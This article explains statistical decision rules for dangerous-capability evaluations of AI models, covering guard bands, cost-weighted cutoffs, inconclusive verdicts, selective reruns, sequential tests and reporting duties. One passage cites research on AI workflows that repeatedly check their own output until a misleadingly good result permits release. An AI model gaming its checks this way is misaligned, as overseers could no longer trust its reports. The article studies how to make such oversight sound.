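The simplest rule, which measurement specialists call simple acceptance, compares the score with the cutoff and ignores the standard error. A score of 0.81 is then above the cutoff and 0.79 is below, although the two are less than half a standard error apart. According to OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for industrial and legal measurement, the rule's chance of error can reach 50% when a measured value is very close to the limit.

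Under a stricter rule, an evaluator places a model below the cutoff only if the whole 95% interval lies below it. The interval around 0.81 runs from 0.71 to 0.91, so the evaluator can't rule the capability out. The same is true of a score of 0.77, which simple acceptance would place below the cutoff. To rule the capability out, the evaluator would need a score of about 0.70 or lower.

The evaluator can get almost the same result by subtracting a safety margin, set as a multiple of the standard error, from the cutoff and comparing the score with the lower cutoff. A margin of two standard errors lowers the cutoff to 0.70. If the evaluator has already estimated the standard error from a pilot, they can announce the lower cutoff before the test. Exact intervals are still better for very small tests and for scores near 0 or 1.

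### Guard bands in industry

Industrial laboratories call such a margin a guard band. A laboratory testing wastewater for mercury might accept only samples that measure well below the legal limit, so that it rarely accepts a sample over the limit because of measurement error. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists several common guard bands. The table applies four of them to the example.

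| Margin, in standard errors | Working cutoff | Chance of missing a true score of 0.80 | Chance of a false alarm at a true score of 0.75 | Chance of a false alarm at a true score of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.66 | 0.717 | 5% | 75% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.1% | 98% | 84% |

A wider margin always reduces missed capabilities but increases false alarms. Only a more precise test reduces both. If the evaluator halved the standard error to 0.025, a margin of two standard errors would put the working cutoff at 0.75. The chance of missing a model at 0.80 would still be 2%, but the chance of a false alarm for a model at 0.70 would fall from 50% to 2%.

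Sometimes the margin belongs above the limit. Police want to be sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard error of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, so officers who want to be 99.9% sure should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. A margin above the cutoff would suit an AI evaluation if an above-cutoff verdict led directly to a drastic step, such as halting development, provided that a lower cutoff had already triggered safeguards and further tests.

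Where the margin sits also affects a developer's incentives. If it is below the cutoff, an imprecise test makes it harder to rule a capability out, so the developer has a reason to run more items. If it is above, imprecision benefits the developer. With a cutoff of 0.80, a standard error of 0.05 and a margin of two standard errors, a model would have to score 0.90 before anyone acted. Regulators can remove the incentive to keep tests imprecise by setting the margin themselves. ILAC cites the World Anti-Doping Agency, which bases its margin on the largest standard error it will accept, so every laboratory uses the same limit however precise its own equipment is.

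Guard bands cover only the errors that the standard error includes. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant bias it knows about. AI evaluators usually can't correct for weak elicitation, so they need a separate allowance for it.

### The cost-based rule

A margin of two standard errors is a convention. An evaluator can instead set the margin by comparing how bad each of the two errors would be. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle, which is to choose the verdict with the lower expected loss.

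Let *P* be the probability that the true score is above the cutoff, given the observed score. Let *C*_F be the cost of a false alarm and *C*_M the cost of a missed capability. A below-cutoff verdict is wrong with probability *P*, so its expected cost is *P* × *C*_M. An above-cutoff verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *P*, so its expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *C*_F. The evaluator should treat the model as above the cutoff when

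*P* × *C*_M ≥ ( 1 − *P* ) × *C*_F

Collecting the terms in *P* gives

*P* ≥ *C*_F / ( *C*_F + *C*_M )

If a missed capability is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%. At a score of 0.81, *P* is 58%. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 11.6 units for a below-cutoff verdict and 0.42 for an above-cutoff verdict. Even at a score of 0.77, *P* is 27%, still well above 4.8%, so the evaluator should treat the model as above the cutoff.

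Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same rule for approving manufacturing processes and convert it into a margin. Their margin is above the cutoff because a high score is desirable in their setting, whereas here it is below. A bell curve has 4.8% of its area more than 1.67 standard errors above its center, so the working cutoff for a ratio of 1 to 20 is 0.80 − 1.67 × 0.05, or about 0.717.

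| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a missed capability | Treat as above the cutoff when *P* is at least | Margin, in standard errors | Working cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.65 |

The working cutoff moves by only seven points between ratios of 1 to 20 and 1 to 1,000, so two people who disagree enormously about how a release delay compares with a small chance of mass casualties would still agree about most scores. This matters because the obvious objection to the rule is that nobody can make that comparison precisely. They would probably also agree that simple acceptance, which implies a ratio of 1 to 1, is wrong for a test when an error could lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards. In Jiang and Yang's simulations, too, accounting for how harmful each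 error is mainly changed decisions near the threshold.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, it counts the full harm of a missed capability for a model at 0.801 and none for a model at 0.799, though the two are about equally dangerous. Second, *P* depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose results from earlier models suggested a true score of about 0.65, give or take 0.10. Combining that estimate with the observed 0.81 gives a best guess of 0.778 and lowers *P* from 58% to 31%. At a ratio of 1 to 20, the earlier evidence doesn't change the verdict for this score, but it would for an observed score of 0.72. Since a new model may be a sudden improvement on its predecessors, it seems safer not to let their results lower *P*.

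### An inconclusive verdict

An evaluator can report a score near the cutoff as inconclusive. If the cutoff is 0.80 and the margin on each side is two standard errors, or 0.10, a score under 0.70 is below, a score over 0.90 is above, and anything between is inconclusive. ILAC describes a similar scheme for instruments, but splits the middle zone at the limit, so the four possible results are pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. Under that scheme, a reading of 0.81 against an upper limit of 0.80 would be a conditional fail.

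BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. In AI evaluation, a developer with a release date may treat "we could not tell" as "we found nothing", so the evaluation plan should specify a default. Given the consequences of a wrong decision, the sensible default is to treat the model as above the cutoff until further evidence puts it below, and to limit how much further evidence the developer may collect.

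Running more of the same test may not show whether the true score is above the cutoff. If the true score is 0.81 and the cutoff is 0.80, the evaluator would need a standard error of about 0.005 to show the difference, which takes 100 times as much data as a standard error of 0.05. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more practical approach, in which developers may start with part of a benchmark and expand to the full set if the first results come close to a level of concern. They can then test specific skills that an attacker would need, and finally simulate large parts of an attack.

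The follow-up should be a test on which capable and incapable models would perform differently. A single failure of the expert campaign that Kaur imagined would cut the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five failures would cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. In the example, where the chance that the model is above the cutoff starts at 58%, one failure of Kaur's original campaign would lower it to 13%. A second, independent failure would lower it to 1.7%, which is low enough to judge the model below the cutoff at a cost ratio of 1 to 20.

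### Rerunning after an unwelcome score

A developer whose model scores 0.81, just over the cutoff, may suspect bad luck and run the evaluation again. This biases the verdict toward finding the model below the cutoff, unless the developer also reruns evaluations that come out just under it, at 0.79.

A model with a true score of 0.77 has a 27% chance of scoring above the cutoff on each run, so three runs will all land above it only 2% of the time. A developer who runs the evaluation three times and reports the most favorable score will therefore report one below the cutoff 98% of the time. That result is correct for this model, but reporting the most favorable score can also place models below the cutoff when their true scores are above it.

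| True score | Below the cutoff in one run | Below the cutoff in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.81 | 42% | 81% |
| 0.83 | 27% | 62% |
| 0.85 | 16% | 40% |

Readers who see only the final score also learn less from it when there have been selective reruns. A below-cutoff result from one planned run is 2.6 times as likely for a model at 0.77 as for one at 0.83, but after selective reruns it is only 1.6 times as likely.

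Averaging the runs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the developer stops if the first score is below the cutoff, and otherwise runs the evaluation twice more and reports the average of all three scores. A model at 0.83 would end up below the cutoff 33% of the time, compared with 15% if the developer always ran the evaluation three times and averaged the scores. The extra runs are valid, but the developer does them only when they could bring the result below the cutoff.

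Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study AI systems that repeatedly produce and check their own work. They prove that without a limit on the number of checks, a false release can become certain, even if each check has only a small chance of giving a misleadingly good result. If that chance is 5% and the checks are independent, 20 checks have a 64% chance of giving at least one such result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes how easily this happens in practice when a team watches a reliability dashboard and ships once the number looks good enough.

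Some reruns are legitimate, such as when test software crashes or a grader returns an empty response. Evaluators can guard against selective reruns by writing down which faults justify one, checking every run for those faults whatever its score, and reporting the runs they discard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn of a related habit, in which developers dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then build new tests to justify the dismissal.

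### Sequential tests

Extra trials do no harm if the plan allows for them. In a sequential test, the evaluator checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s.

The earlier plan for telling a success rate of 80% from one of 70% needed about 110 trials. To run it as a sequential test, the evaluator keeps track of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 70%, divided by their probability if it is 80%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, and each unsuccessful trial multiplies it by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. The stopping boundaries come from the plan's two error limits, α = 0.05 for missed capabilities and β = 0.20 for false alarms:

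- Place the model below the cutoff when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.
- Stop without ruling the capability out when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α) = 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21.
- Otherwise, run another trial.

Seven failures in a row would end the test with a below-cutoff verdict, and twelve successes in a row would end it with an above-cutoff verdict. Wald's approximations give an average length of about 68 trials if the true rate is 70% and 52 if it is 80%. The 68-trial average is 38% shorter than the fixed plan, close to the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models that lack the capability.

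The saving is smaller for the models hardest to judge. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, note that the test can run longer than a fixed one when the true rate lies between the two design values. In this example, a model with a true rate of 75% would need about 80 trials on average, but roughly a quarter of tests would run past 110 trials. Ho and Thomas, who run product experiments at the software company Atlassian, therefore set a maximum length and a default conclusion for tests that reach it. For a dangerous capability, the default should be that the evaluator has not ruled it out. The median saving across Ho and Thomas's real experiments was 45.5%, though most product changes have little effect and are quick to abandon.

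Wald's boundaries control the error rates only approximately, but an evaluator who waits for a ratio of 20 instead of 16 is guaranteed to miss a capability at 80% at most 5% of the time, even with unplanned looks at the data or extra trials. If the true rate is exactly 80%, each trial multiplies the ratio by 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1 on average, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, and the same limit applies to the ratio. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

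The trials still have to be independent, so a claim about a whole domain needs a new item for each trial, with the items in random order. The success rate at the moment of stopping is also a biased estimate. The seven straight failures, for example, would give an observed rate of 0% for a model whose true rate might be 70%. Ho and Thomas correct for this bias. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies between runs, which can make results harder to reproduce.

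Another kind of stopping rule ends testing when the score is precise enough, rather than when the verdict is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents UK AISI software that applies such a rule, stopping once the interval around a score is narrow enough. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

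Those differences are trivial for describing a model's general ability, but a difference of 0.022 can move a score of 0.81 below 0.80. An evaluator who uses this method to reach a verdict should require more precision near the cutoff. Pilditch adds extra caution for models that succeed less than 1% of the time, because stopping early could hide a rare success. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so this feature had to be checked in a separate analysis.

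### Testing successive models

Developers test one model after another, which gives them more chances to notice a capability. If each evaluation has a 27% chance of missing the capability, and the errors are independent, evaluations of three successive models will all miss it only 2% of the time. But the developer may have released two models without the right safeguards before the third evaluation detects it. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms.

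Bova and colleagues model the delay between AI models crossing a danger threshold and tests detecting it. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that each new model is one unit more dangerous than the last. The tests' detection rate can vary with the level of danger. If the rate is constant at *r*, the chance that tests still haven't detected the crossing *x* units past the threshold is e^(−*rx*). The paper's illustrative results imply rates of about 2 for the stronger tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones. In two of its cases, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had built harder tests.

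| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when tests do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Close to 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

With less testing, the average detection delay for the weak tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out crossings that are never detected. A developer that reviews how quickly its tests caught past capabilities could be misled by the same omission.

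The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that danger has one dimension and that tests never give false alarms. Its main practical lesson, that developers need tests on both sides of the threshold, doesn't depend on the exact figures. A suite that becomes too easy just past the threshold can miss the crossing altogether.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a model could reach a capability threshold before the next one. The evaluator can allow for this by widening the margin. If scores on the task have been rising by 0.02 a month and the next evaluation is three months away, subtracting another 0.06 from the cost-based working cutoff of 0.717 lowers it to about 0.66. Because elicitation also improves after a release, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for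 a limited time and specifying when to test again.

### What a report must state

An outsider can check a verdict only if the report includes:

- the cutoff, when the developer set it and what action it triggers
- the model version, tools and elicitation methods
- whether the score is meant for the chosen items or a wider domain
- the number of items and trials, and how the developer combined them into a score
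- the standard error and the sources of variation it includes
- the decision rule, including any margin and what follows an inconclusive result
- the stopping rule, and every run the developer carried out or discarded

Publishing the result of every trial on every item would be better still, because readers could then recalculate the standard error themselves. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, already requires labs to document the decision rule behind a statement of conformity and its risk of error, and to report the measurement uncertainty when it affects the result. For the real score of 0.81, Anthropic published neither a standard error nor the number of attempts.

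AI law requires less detail. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, what safety margins they used and when the explanation would no longer hold. The code does not set the size of the margin, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than the public. When large developers release a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not require standard errors or trial counts. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California approach. A developer could probably satisfy the California law by reporting that a model scored 0.81 against a cutoff of 0.80, without saying how many times it had run the test.
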